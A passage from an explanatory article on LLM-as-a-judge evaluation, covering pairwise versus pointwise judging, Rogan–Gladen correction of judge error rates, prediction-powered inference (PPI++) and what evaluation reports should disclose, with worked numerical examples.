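Many benchmarks report how often a model wins side-by-side comparisons. This win rate can't be converted into an average score, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose model A's answers to ten prompts all deserve a 4, while model B's deserve a 5 on six prompts and a 1 on four. Model B wins 60% of the comparisons, but its average score is 3.4, lower than model A's 4.

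The two formats also lead to different errors. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and rewrote the one a judge had ranked lower to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four open judges then switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of side-by-side comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they scored each answer alone.

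Direct scoring may look steadier partly because it is less sensitive to differences of any kind. In a second test, where the answers followed their instructions equally well, direct scores tied in 85% to 93% of pairs, while side-by-side judging produced ties in only 2% to 7%. The ties were correct in this test, but a judge that ties most pairs will also miss some real differences. On MT-Bench, Tripathi and colleagues did not independently check that the rewriting left the quality unchanged, and some of the wordier answers may have been better.

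### Correcting yes-or-no verdicts

If a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, a researcher can estimate its error rates from a sample that people have labelled and correct its overall result. The correction uses sensitivity, the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and specificity, the share of bad answers that it rejects. The observed rate is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. Rearranging the equation that showed how errors can cancel out in FActScore gives

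*true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. The table shows how quite different results from two judges can imply the same true rate.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
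|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 70% | 56.7% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Specificity | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Calculation | (0.70 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) | (0.567 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) |
| True rate | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Without the correction, a model scored by judge A would appear 13 points better than an equally good model scored by judge B.

The corrected rate is much less certain than the raw one because it relies on estimated error rates. Suppose judge A evaluates 1,000 answers, and people label a random sample of 200 other answers from the same model. The 95% confidence interval for the raw rate extends about 3 points on either side. For the corrected rate, it runs from roughly 57% to 76%.

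Averaging those 200 labels alone would give a narrower interval, about 60% to 73%. Averaging new human labels can therefore work better than using them for correction. Lee and colleagues found that it did for all seven judges they tested on votes from the LMSys Arena. On AlpacaEval, however, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough that the corrected estimate had lower variance.

The formula is unreliable when the judge is little better than chance. The denominator, Youden's *J*, is then close to zero, so a small error in the estimated error rates causes a large error in the corrected rate. The formula can also give impossible values. If judge A accepted only 20% of answers, the corrected rate would be −17%, which probably means that the estimated error rates don't apply to those answers.

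As with FActScore, the judge's error rates can differ between response models. Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.8 for the first model and 0.6 for the second. The judge then accepts 62% of the first model's answers and 70% of the second's. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 60% and 71%, which widens the false gap from 8 points to 11.

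*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more severe case, using exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. When Mistral Large judged the answers, Gemma was 12.7 points behind on the raw verdicts. After both models' scores were corrected with the same error rates, Gemma was 33.0 points behind, and still 19.4 points behind at the favourable end of the 95% interval.

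The judge's *J* was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, was too wide to choose between them.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses human labels to correct the judge's average. It starts with the judge's average over a large set of answers, then adds the average difference (human label minus judge's verdict) on a labelled sample. The method also works for scores such as 1 to 5, because it needs only averages.

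A refinement called PPI++ lets the researcher decide how much to rely on the judge:

*estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the sample)*

Suppose people accept 66% of the answers in the sample. The judge accepts 72% of the same answers but only 70% of the rest, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier. With λ = 1, the original method, the estimate is 66 + (70 − 72), or 64%. With λ = 0.5, it is 65%. With λ = 0, it is 66%, the human average.

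The method normally sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so it gives a poor judge little weight. For judge A and the same 200 labels and 1,000 other answers, the 95% interval would be a little over ±5 points, compared with ±6.5 points using the labels alone and almost ±10 points using the Rogan–Gladen formula.

PPI++ generally needs human labels for each response model, so it requires more labeling than reusing one set of error rates, but it handled Fiedler's comparisons better. In mathematics, where the two models were only 0.3 points apart, it estimated a difference of 0.9 points in the wrong direction with Mistral Large, though the interval included the true value. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and the true difference was outside the interval.

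The labelled sample also has to resemble the answers being scored. Suppose a researcher reuses labels from an older set in which half the answers were right. Judge A would have accepted 60% of that set, which is 10 points too high. Subtracting 10 points from its 70% on the new set gives 60%, although the true rate is 66.7%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 66.7% if the judge's sensitivity and specificity hadn't changed, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. Which correction is better depends on whether the share of good answers or the judge's error rates are more likely to change.

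### What a report must state

Few researchers provide the information needed for such corrections. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a 2026 analysis by Yang and colleagues, which found that fewer than 8% of text-generation papers that used a judge model explicitly checked it against human judgment.

Fiedler recommends that researchers state whether a result is raw or corrected, which correction they used, and whether the response models shared one labelled sample. Fiedler also recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* with confidence intervals, along with the difference in *J* between the models being compared. A small difference does not prove that the models can safely share a correction. In the mathematics test, the interval for that difference included zero, but the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two nearly equal models.

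These statistics are of little use unless readers can also reproduce the score. A reusable report needs at least the following details:

| Part of the protocol | What to state |
|---|---|
| Quality measured | The full criterion or rubric, and how the score treats omissions and refusals |
| Judge model | Exact version, dates of the runs, temperature and reasoning settings |
| Prompt and evidence | Full text of the prompt, any examples, and the source, reference or dated knowledge source |
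| Score | Scale, method of reading it out, number of runs, averaging, penalties and treatment of invalid answers |
| Texts | All prompts and responses, and any items left out |
| Human check | Number and kind of raters, their instructions, their agreement with each other, and the judge's agreement with them on similar texts |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval, and whether it covers the choice of texts, the labelled sample and repeated runs of the judge |

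Anyone reporting a FActScore result must also name the model that split the text into facts, because the choice of splitter and judge can together change a score by tens of points.

### Comparisons that remain valid

The safest comparison is between response models that answered the same prompts and were scored under one unchanged protocol. The researcher should calculate the difference prompt by prompt, so that hard prompts affect both models equally, and report an uncertainty interval for it. This comparison still assumes the judge makes similar errors on both models' answers, which only human labels for both sets of answers can confirm.

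If two protocols measure the same quality on the same outputs, readers can compare the protocols' rankings but not their scores. A difference is more credible when several independent judges confirm it than when it depends on a single judge, as Yi-34B-Chat's fourth place did. Readers can also compare how well two protocols agree with human ratings, if the ratings and the measure of agreement are the same for both.

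Corrected rates from different judges are comparable if they estimate the same thing, such as the share of answers to a fixed set of prompts that people would accept under fixed instructions, and if their intervals are narrow enough for the comparison to be informative.

New results can still be compared with older ones if the older responses are public. Anyone can then use the same current judge to score both sets of responses, without having to convert the old scores.
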